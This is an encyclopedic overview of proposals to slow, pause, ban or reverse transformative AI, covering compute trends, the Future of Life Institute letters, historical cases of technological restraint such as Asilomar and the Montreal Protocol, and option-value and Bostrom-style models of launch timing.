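# Slowing, Pausing or Reversing the Arrival of Transformative AI

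## What slowing, pausing and reversing mean

Since about 2000, scientists, campaigners and lawmakers have proposed holding back artificial intelligence (AI) before it reaches or passes human ability. Some want to slow progress, some want to pause it, and others want to ban the most powerful systems or withdraw ones already in use. They are concerned with the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed a definition of this kind in 2016. It is based on the effect on society and does not specify what sort of system causes it.

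### The systems in question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. Researchers set different thresholds for both. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) defines AGI as a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines it as a system about as able as the median person on most such tasks. The report's threshold for superintelligence is unusually high. The system should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and should finish perhaps ten times sooner.

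The choice of definition greatly affects both forecasts and laws. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares two answers from the same large 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These dates are now out of date, but the 69-year gap between them comes from the wording of the question. Similarly, a law against superintelligence as DeepMind defines it would permit much that a law with a lower threshold would forbid.

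Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems that exist at a given time, so the term covers different systems each year. OpenAI's GPT-4 was at the frontier in March 2023 and is far behind it now.

To make a frontier model, a developer first needs compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI. It gathers data, mostly text, code and images, and increasingly material generated by earlier models. Its researchers choose the algorithms, which determine how the model is built and how it learns. In training, the chips run the data through the model in batches, and after each batch the algorithm adjusts billions of internal numbers (the weights) so that the model predicts the data a little better. Further rounds reward the model for answers that people or automatic checks mark as good. After testing the model, the developer either keeps the weights on its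 own servers and sells access, or publishes them for anyone to download. A government can intervene at any of these points, for instance by limiting chip sales, licensing training runs or setting conditions on release.

These inputs grow at different speeds. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and that spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade. Better algorithms contribute roughly another threefold a year by cutting the compute needed for a given result. Multiplying these gives 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute", with wide uncertainty about each factor. Limiting one input therefore slows progress without stopping it. If spending on hardware stayed flat, the other two factors would still give 1.5 × 3 = 4.5-fold growth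 a year (probably somewhat less, since researchers need chips to find better algorithms).

### Four aims

In a **slowdown**, progress continues, but at a deliberately lower rate. OpenAI described one in early 2023, writing that the most advanced efforts might at some point agree "to limit the rate of growth of compute used for creating new models". Under such an agreement, each model could still be larger than the last. The passage became widely known when *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, quoted it and went further by calling for a pause.

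A **pause** is a temporary stop to making frontier AI more capable that usually leaves existing systems in use. In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Nine days later, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff explained that other AI research and the use of products already on the market could continue. They suggested setting the limit by the amount of computation in a training run. A single company can also pause, as OpenAI reported doing in "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026), when it stopped training its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026.

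AI's effects on society would continue to change during a pause of this kind. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Even if governments halted every frontier training run, existing abilities could still spread from a few rich laboratories to almost everyone, as long as chipmaking and efficiency research carried on.

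A **ban** is a prohibition with no planned end. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Nobody can put a date on either condition, so a company planning its spending would have to treat the prohibition as permanent. Some signatories may still think of it as a long pause, because it would end if both conditions were met.

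**Reversal** means removing a capability, a system or a dependence that already exists. An AI company does this on a small scale when it retires an old model. Larger examples are found only outside AI, such as when the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and then destroyed its stocks.

Arguments about restraint are often confused because the two sides have different aims in mind. The objection that a ban would forfeit new medicines has much less force against a six-month stop, and pointing out that a pause is short won't reassure someone who thinks the problem needs decades. The 2023 letter contributed to some of this confusion. It proposed a six-month pause but sought shared safety protocols, new regulators and a system of audits, and the Future of Life Institute conceded in its answers to questions that the governance measures would take longer than six months.

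### Degrees of irreversibility

Much of the case for caution rests on the thought that nobody could undo the arrival of transformative AI. Irreversibility comes in degrees, however. Schubert and Garfinkel (2017), in *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*, define the reversibility of leaving state A for state B as the inverse of the direct cost of getting back:

reversibility (A → B) = 1 / direct cost (B → A)

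Dyeing a white cloth black is easy, but making it white again takes far more work, so dyeing has low reversibility. If a change cannot be undone, the cost of reversing it is infinite and its reversibility is zero. Only the cost of the switch itself counts. If a government returned a built-up national park to wilderness, that cost would include demolishing buildings, replanting trees and bringing in animals. The tax lost from displaced businesses would be counted separately.

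This measure leaves out changes that disappear by themselves, which the essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* covers. An effect can fade because the world drifts back to where it was, or because the same thing would have happened a little later anyway. Suppose campaigners draw politicians' attention to an issue and later decide that doing so was a mistake. If they stop campaigning, other business may push the issue off the agenda. Or the issue may have been bound to become prominent, and the campaigners only made that happen sooner. Its author expects fading to matter more than active repair, because the only examples of repair the author could think of were weak or involved things like misleading people.

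How irreversible a change is depends on whether its effect fades if people leave it alone, and on how hard it would be to undo. A company that pauses training can start again, though it will have lost time and left chips idle, and a pause with an end date lapses unless somebody renews it. Publishing a model's weights can't be undone once thousands of people hold copies, because no one can collect them all. But the effect of publishing may still fade. If a rival would have published an equally good model three months later, the decision only made such a model available roughly three months sooner.

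A technology is usually harder to reverse than a decision about it, because the knowledge of how to build it remains. Chips wear out and go out of date, and a developer can delete a model that exists only on its own servers, but people will still know how to rebuild the model, and doing so will take less compute as algorithms improve. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the compute needed to rebuild today's best model falls to a ninth after two years and to 1/243 after five. Whoever removed the model would have to monitor a growing number of people able to make it again. Writing about nanotechnology in *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) warned that once many parties share a secret or a technology, it becomes extremely hard to stop it spreading further.

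Social conditions can be hard to reverse even when the old methods survive. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, expect that AGIs will become ever more difficult to replace as they take over more decisions. They also note that the number of working horses in Britain fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million by 1924. They use this to warn about human wages, but it also illustrates dependence. People in 1924 still knew how to plough with a horse, but going back would have meant breeding the animals, growing their feed and rebuilding the trades around them, which became harder each year. Such dependence tends to deepen if left alone, but it need not become absolute, and a society can keep reversal fairly easy by keeping some people in practice.

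### From relinquishment to prohibition

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, set off much of the modern debate with an article in *Wired* magazine in 2000. Joy feared technologies that can copy themselves, including engineered organisms, nanoscale machines and intelligent robots. He proposed "relinquishment", by which he meant that people should stop developing the most dangerous of these technologies and pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. He cited the American renunciation of biological weapons as a precedent, but admitted that compliance would be harder to check for technologies with large commercial uses. That October, the inventor Ray Kurzweil replied in *Promise and Peril* (2000), where he argued that the developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

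Bostrom agreed with Kurzweil that preventing a commercially valuable technology is "probably impossible", but thought that people could still influence the order in which technologies arrive. He used the term differential technological development for the policy of delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the dangerous ones, such as vaccines against biological weapons. He wanted superintelligence to arrive early, because it could help with other dangers and humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway.

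A decade later the field treated AGI as the main danger. Sotala and Yampolskiy sorted society's possible responses into doing nothing, integrating AGIs into society, regulating research, enhancing humans to keep up, and giving up AGI research. They thought Bostrom's policy was difficult to apply because nobody knows for certain what to delay. Work on AGI looks dangerous while the safety problems remain unsolved, but one can also argue for doing it early, while primitive hardware keeps progress gradual. They still supported regulation, because they considered an arms race one of the worst possible outcomes, but they did not expect regulation soon. They also cited the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that governments might act only after an "AGI Sputnik", a feat that made the prospect of AGI plain to everyone, and that AGI might then arrive before they had finished negotiating a treaty.

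For many people, GPT-4 was something like that feat. The open letter calling for a six-month pause came about a week after GPT-4's release and gathered 31,810 signatures, but the pause did not happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, thought the request too weak and wanted an indefinite stop. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause. When the six months ran out, the institute published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025.

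*Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes the difference in tone between the institute's letter and its later statement as a shift from "pause" to "prohibition". The statement has drawn 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the letter, but signing online takes little effort, so the count is weak evidence of what voters would accept. In September 2026, the British member of parliament Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and in the United States Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Neither bill had become law by early December.

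### The position in December 2026

The models these bills are meant to restrain can do far more than GPT-4 could. Genewein and colleagues list examples that include a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow (a famous open problem) and the translation of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. AI has also found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the strongest public models, and the leading laboratories have stronger ones they have not released.

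The leaders' followers are close behind. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?", put the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. For cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI (October 2026) found a gap of six to seven months in "Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber". In 2023 the Future of Life Institute could answer fears about foreign competitors by pointing out that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. By Raschka's figure, that answer no longer works for a pause that only the leaders observe, unless the followers rely so heavily on the leaders' work that they would slow down too.

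## What past attempts to hold back a technology show

A general objection to pausing or banning frontier AI is that if a technology is useful enough, somebody will build it whatever governments decide. History provides a partial test of this claim, because scientists and governments have several times tried to hold back something they knew how to make.

### The inevitability argument

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order regardless of its choices. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Their first evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. In 1876 lawyers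 for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. They also cite similarities between isolated societies. When the Spanish arrived in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids and tax officials, despite more than 10,000 years of separate development. On this view, once the ingredients for an invention exist, anyone who declines to build it leaves it to somebody else.

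Many countries have held back nuclear power, but Barnett and colleagues think this proves little, since coal, gas and hydroelectric dams do the same job at a similar price. The harder test they propose is whether people can forgo a technology that has no substitute and gives its owners a quick, overwhelming advantage. Nuclear weapons spread to several countries despite efforts to contain them. Smugglers defeated Britain's early nineteenth-century ban on exporting industrial machinery, and American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. Barnett and colleagues accept human cloning as an exception, but point out that it would take decades to give any country an advantage and has been feasible for only about a generation.

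Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, disputes both steps. The peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but never on carts, so a society can have an invention and not put it to practical use. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago also calls the theory unfalsifiable, because its defenders can say of any abandoned technology that it must have lacked a decisive advantage. That complaint is fair to the broad claim but less fair to the narrower one, since a historian could judge whether a technology had substitutes before looking up what became of it. Drago's better point is that governments and investors paid for solar and wind power long before either source could compete with coal, and so created a substitute that had not existed.

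Simultaneous invention shows what happens when several people are free to try, but it is weak evidence of what happens when the law forbids all of them from trying. Barnett and colleagues also concede that governments may be able to delay a technology even if they cannot forgo it. Their argument therefore counts much more against a lasting ban than against a pause.

### Five attempts at restraint

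In the early 1970s, biologists learned to splice genes from one species into another, often using a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In July 1974, Paul Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to stop two types of experiment. *Trust in Science*, a paper on gene editing, describes one type as giving self-copying DNA new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other as combining such DNA with DNA from animal viruses. Many scientists protested, but all of them complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

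The halt lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* still deferred a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines in July 1976, and could enforce them because it funded most of the research. It relaxed them as experience showed the dangers were small. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, credited the success to scientists raising the alarm themselves, before opposing camps had formed. He doubted the method would work for disputes in which people had money or religious convictions at stake.

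The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other ozone-destroying chemicals that manufacturers already used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. A small number of companies made most of these chemicals and could sell replacements, although some of the replacements later proved to be strong greenhouse gases. Richer countries paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch. PauseAI's campaign page *The Feasibility of a Pause* says that 197 countries took part and that emissions of ozone-depleting substances have fallen by more than 99% since 1986. Scientists can detect cheating by measuring gases in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

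South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then voluntarily given them up. It made six, in a programme that cost about $200 million over ten years, according to Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee that dismantled them. In August 1977, foreign powers spotted preparations for a test in the Kalahari desert. The government abandoned the site under diplomatic pressure but went on to build the bombs in secret. Stumpf thinks outside pressure eventually backfired, because the United States lost what leverage it had when it cut off fuel for South Africa's civilian reactors.

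As Cuban troops left Angola and Namibia became independent, South Africa's government saw more to gain from ending its isolation than from keeping its nuclear bombs, according to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear dangers. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction in February 1990, and workers had finished by September 1991. He did not tell parliament about the programme until March 1993.

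Governments have had less success in policing biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in March 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile them. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) counts 188 member states and no documented biological attack by one state on another in fifty years. But the treaty has no provisions for verification, and the Soviet Union, which had helped to draft it, secretly expanded its own programme, using a civilian agency called Biopreparat as cover. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme only in 1992. The absence of attacks is also weaker evidence of the treaty's success than it looks, since the strongest states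 had nuclear weapons and little need for biological ones.

The newest of these restraints covers heritable changes to the genes of human embryos. The organisers of a December 2015 summit declared it irresponsible to start pregnancies with edited embryos until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Anyone with fertility-clinic skills and cheap gene-editing tools could ignore them. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. Scientists around the world condemned the work, a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison, and China later made such experiments a crime.

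| Case | What people restricted | Visibility | Cost of abstaining | Substitute | How long it lasted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | Two types of gene-splicing experiment | Low in the laboratory, but the field was small and published its work | Some months of research | Other experiments, then weakened bacteria | July 1974 to February 1975 | Containment rules replaced it |
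| Montreal Protocol | CFCs and other ozone-depleting chemicals | High: few producers, and traces in the air | Moderate: new chemicals and equipment | Yes, for most uses | In force since 1989 | Continues, after at least one serious breach |
| South African disarmament | The country's own six nuclear weapons | Test site visible, bombs hidden | Low once the threat had eased | Diplomacy and conventional forces | Since 1990–91 | Continues |
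| Biological Weapons Convention | Developing, making and storing biological weapons | Very low | Low for states with other weapons | Nuclear and conventional weapons | In force since 1975 | Continues, though the Soviet Union breached it from the start |
| Germline-editing norm | Pregnancies from gene-edited embryos | Low until birth | Low for most families | Usually, testing embryos for disease | About three years before the known breach | Continues, with tougher law in China |

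These cases disprove the claim that people always build what they can. They are only weak evidence against the narrower claim of Barnett and colleagues, because no one in these cases gave up a large, quick advantage that nothing else could provide.

### When a lot of money was at stake

AI Impacts, a research group, has looked for cases closer to that test. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects situations in which someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall on others. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher there, investigated three:

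- **Geoengineering.** Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could offset global warming for $1–10 billion a year and bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year. Opposition from climate scientists and activists has stopped even small experiments.
- **Nuclear power.** Some countries forgo tens of billions of dollars a year, and thousands of lives that cleaner air would save. American safety rules raised construction costs about tenfold.
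- **Human challenge trials.** Deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran such a trial until regulators had approved several vaccines.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* explains how this happened. Regulators are blamed if they approve something harmful but get little credit if they approve something good, so they lean towards refusal. Limits on use also slow improvement. Builders normally learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it, but once American utilities cut back their reactor orders, nuclear power stayed expensive, and the high price put off new buyers. Norms among scientists can be powerful but easily broken. After the editor of a leading climate journal defied the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold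 in two years.

AI Impacts acknowledges that the main weakness of these examples is that it is unclear who could have collected the money. The health benefits of nuclear power go to everyone who breathes cleaner air, and a vaccine maker might not have earned much more by finishing a month earlier. The amount that anyone actually gave up may therefore have been closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion. AI companies expect to charge for most of the value they create, so for the same benefit to society, they have much more money to gain by going ahead.

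AI Impacts' evidence on how long pauses last is more encouraging for a pause. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* finds that most of the global pauses on record lasted around 50 years, without a police state to enforce them. Countries that build reactors today still use types designed before 1970. The paper also reports that Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote the inevitability argument, had earlier suggested that ordinary regulation might hold back AI research for 50 years, though not for 1,000. Supporters of a pause and believers in inevitability may therefore disagree more about whether decades of delay would be worthwhile than about whether delay is possible.

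### What the record leaves out

Any list of past technologies is biased against examples of successful restraint, because people remember the weapons that armies used and the treaties that failed better than the projects that nobody built. Few people know that the physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb, hundreds of thousands of times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) points to many strategically promising technologies that people delayed or never built, even though contemporaries had thought them inevitable.

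Counting every abandoned project leads to the opposite error, because many were bad investments. Nuclear-powered aircraft were dangerous, but they were also very expensive. Electric cars lost their early share of the American market around the time of the First World War, and historians can blame either fashion or poor batteries. Only the fashion explanation would be evidence about people's ability to choose. The AI Impacts definition avoids this error by requiring that someone gave up real value. However, AI Impacts found its cases by brainstorming and asking around for promising examples, and nobody has a reliable count of the failures. The cases therefore show that restraint is possible, but not how often it succeeds.

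### How frontier AI compares

Restraint held best where outsiders could see the activity, few parties had to agree, abstaining meant giving up little, and the people doing the work believed the danger was real. But there are so few cases, chosen for different reasons, that no one can say which conditions caused restraint to hold.

Frontier AI development is fairly visible. A large data centre is easier to find than a germ laboratory, and training a frontier model takes many chips. But AI Impacts warns that, from outside, a building used to train an AI may look just like one used to update a search engine. The small number of parties also favours restraint. PauseAI notes that only ASML makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and that TSMC manufactures most of those chips. A handful of laboratories lead, although others are only months behind.

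AI looks hardest to hold back when judged by what a country would give up. It can in principle help with almost any kind of work, so a country that held back alone would risk falling behind in most industries and in defence. A narrow restriction would mean giving up less. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a ban could leave today's chatbots in use and make exceptions for medical AI. The supplement also questions how much anyone would gain by going ahead, since nobody can profit from a superintelligence that kills its makers. That gives people a reason to stop only if they believe a superintelligence would do so. Berg's colleagues were willing to stop because they took the risk seriously, whereas AI researchers disagree about the risk from AI, and many have built careers and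 companies on developing it.

Technical knowledge is also hard to contain. South Africa could melt down its uranium, but people who know the methods behind a frontier model take that knowledge with them when they change companies. AI Impacts replies that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread, and that algorithms would improve more slowly once a long pause had sent money and talent elsewhere. This is a reason to stop before a dangerous system exists.

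The older restraints could also survive some cheating. Nuclear waste grows roughly in proportion to the number of power stations, so a few extra stations would add only a little more, and the germline norm held after three edited children were born. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a major power hid a vast programme from its treaty partners for well over a decade. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, as many advocates of a ban believe, a treaty that worked only as well as that one would not be good enough.

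## Deciding whether delay is worth its cost

Even if people can delay a technology for some years, they still have to decide whether the delay is worth what is lost by waiting. Economists developed a standard way to think about such choices in the 1970s, for decisions about wild land.

### The value of waiting

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Two papers reached this idea independently in 1974. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* examines whether to develop a natural area now or leave it alone until people know more about its worth. Waiting has value because the land can still be developed later, whereas the wilderness can't be recovered once it is built on. Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will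 choose irreversible projects too often.

A case with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose that building a powerful AI system now has a 70% chance of producing a benefit of 100 and a 30% chance of doing harm of 200 that nobody can undo. The expected value is

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10

If the only alternative is never to build, building is the better choice. Now suppose the builders can wait, at a cost of 10 in postponed benefits, and that waiting reveals which case holds. They then build only in the good case, and waiting is worth

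0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 − 10 = 60

Waiting is six times as valuable as building now because it avoids the loss of 200. But if the builders learn nothing by waiting, they face the same gamble later and lose 10 from the delay, so waiting is worth 10 − 10 = 0.

Most real delays would fall in between. A delay with probability q of revealing the truth is worth 60q, which beats building at once whenever q is above one in six. Irreversibility matters as much as learning. If the builders could switch off a bad system after losing only 20, building at once would be worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 20 = 64, slightly more than waiting. A supporter of delay therefore has to show that the harm would be hard to undo, that people would learn something from the extra time, and that whoever is in charge would act on what they learned. Proposals to strengthen governments' ability to act later, sometimes called radical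 optionality, rely on similar reasoning.

### Precaution on both sides

There are no agreed probabilities for how AI will turn out, and the precautionary principle is a rule for deciding without them. Governments adopted a mild version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. Stronger versions put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead, as the 2025 statement on superintelligence does.

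In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) uses evolutionary history to argue for caution. Horseshoe crabs have lasted for over 450 million years without general intelligence, about 1,500 times as long as modern humans, who already face dangers of their own making. Klotz suspects that general intelligence itself endangers whoever has it, so even a well-behaved AGI would bring that danger. This is weak evidence, because horseshoe crabs are rare survivors among countless unintelligent lineages that died out, and only one species has ever had human-like intelligence. But the argument is a fair reminder that there is no long record of general intelligence from which to judge its dangers.

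The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. Keeping a drug off the market, for example, protects people from its side effects but leaves others to die of the disease. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he proposed a narrower rule for irreversible harm, under which regulators who expect to learn more should be willing to pay extra to keep their options open, much as an investor pays for the right to buy a share later. The right amount depends on the size and likelihood of the harm and on what they expect to learn. Sunstein added that precautions can be irreversible too, since money spent on cutting emissions is gone even if the cuts prove unnecessary.

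Delaying AI as a precaution could do irreversible harm if people die whom AI would have saved. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a cure that arrives a year late can't help those who died in the meantime.

### Bostrom's timing model

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) turns this objection into a calculation. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will die without it, whereas other writers have compared it to Russian roulette. The paper takes a person-affecting standpoint, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom leaves for later work the impersonal standpoint, which also counts everyone who might live in the future.

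In the simplest version, the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful launch would cure ageing, so that everyone faced the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for about 1 / 0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

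(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97%

The 97% threshold comes almost entirely from the assumption that success would extend average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. If success extended it only to 60 years, the threshold would be 33%. The threshold also drops if few people get the treatment. If one person in a hundred lived for another 1,400 years and the rest for 40, the average would be 53.6 years and the threshold about 25%. In a reply to readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" based on this model, which leaves out too much.

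A more realistic choice is when to launch. Here Bostrom assumes that safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year, while people keep dying at the present rate. The best launch date is the one that gives people alive today the most expected years of life.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once | At once | At once | At once |
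| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | At once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's table prints 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, but the paper's own formula gives 31.4.)

### Why the best delay rises and then falls

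A simplified version of the model makes the pattern easier to see. Suppose people die at a rate m before launch, and that a successful launch ends death altogether. The launch risk P falls continuously at a rate k. Waiting a little longer lowers the risk by kP per year. It also costs lives, because a fraction m of people die each year and lose the chance, 1 − P, of a good outcome. Waiting pays as long as kP is larger than m(1 − P), so the time to launch is when the two are equal:

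P = m / (m + k)

Take m = 0.025, which corresponds to 40 years of remaining life, and a starting risk of 50%.

- **Slow progress, k = 0.01.** The launch threshold is 0.025 / 0.035, or 71%. The risk is already below that, so the best choice is to launch immediately.
- **Moderate progress, k = 0.1.** The threshold is 20%, and the risk takes about 9 years to fall that far.
- **Fast progress, k = 0.5.** The threshold is just under 5%, and the risk reaches it in about 5 years.

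When safety research progresses slowly, each year of waiting loses many lives and adds very little safety. Faster progress makes waiting worthwhile, so the best delay gets longer. Beyond a certain speed, it gets shorter again because researchers finish most of the useful work sooner. With a starting risk of 50%, the best delay in this simplified model is at most a little over nine years, however fast the research progresses.

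In the model's moderate case, about a fifth of the people alive at the start die of ordinary causes during the nine-year wait, and the survivors then face a one-in-five chance that the launch kills everyone. Even so, an average person's chance of living to see a successful launch rises from 50% to about 64%.

Bostrom then changes what people value. He first discounts future years by 3% a year, then makes life after a launch twice as good as life now, and finally gives people less benefit from each extra year the longer they live. With a 50% starting risk that falls by half each year, the best delay stays between 3.2 and 3.9 years as he adds these changes. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, however, the best choice goes from an immediate launch to a wait of 29 years, back to an immediate launch, and then to a wait of 4.4 years. The model is therefore a reasonable guide only if safety research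 is going fairly quickly, because small disagreements about values decide the result when it is going slowly.

### Fast to AGI, then a short pause

The rate of safety progress probably won't stay constant. Bostrom expects it to jump once AGI exists, because researchers could then test the actual system and use it to help with their work. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, and until then the risk falls by 5% a year. After that it falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, then 25% for a year, 5% for five years and 2% from then on. If the risk today is 50%, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years between AGI's arrival and its wide release. If decision-makers could also speed up development, the best plan would be to get AGI immediately and then pause for the same 1.3 years.

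He also adds safety tests, which bring option value into the model. The system's initial risk is unknown and could be 1%, 99% or one of five values in between. Each test fails with a probability equal to the risk at that moment, so a dangerous system tends to fail repeatedly. The best plan is then to launch early if the tests go well and later if they don't. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the pause by two years. Bostrom notes that tests are useful only if decision-makers let the results change their plans.

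People would also want different launch dates. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving extra weight to the worst-off favors an earlier launch. Someone who considers about seventy years a full life would prefer a later one. Bostrom rejects that view, partly because of a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

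### If future generations count

Concern for future people changes the best launch date more than any of Bostrom's own variations. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recalculated the model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best launch date moved from 8 months away to 11 years away. The longer wait would cut life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,008 and the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%. Every delay in Bostrom's basic table grew by at least four years.

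Someone who cares only about humanity's survival would wait longer still. Bostrom cites an earlier model by Binder (2021) that weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. The launch rule has the same form as before, but m is now the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity. If that chance is 0.1% and k is 0.1, the threshold falls from 20% to about 1%, and a starting risk of 50% takes 39 years to fall that far.

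This difference creates a coordination problem, because better safety methods could prompt a launch that is still far too dangerous. A government that fears for its own survival might use an m closer to 1%, and would then launch at a risk of about 9%. If safety researchers reduced the risk from 15% to 8%, that government would launch, even though humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk was 1%.

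An older calculation by the charity evaluator GiveWell shows how developing AI faster could help humanity survive. The median participant at a conference of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, including 5 percentage points from AI. GiveWell assumed that safe advanced AI would nearly remove the other risks, and asked how much extra AI risk would cancel out the benefit of getting it sooner. The other 14 points, spread over 85 years, come to roughly 0.16 a year. Having safe AI ten years earlier would avoid about 1.6 points, so it would be worth doing only if the hurry raised the 5-point AI risk by less than about a third.

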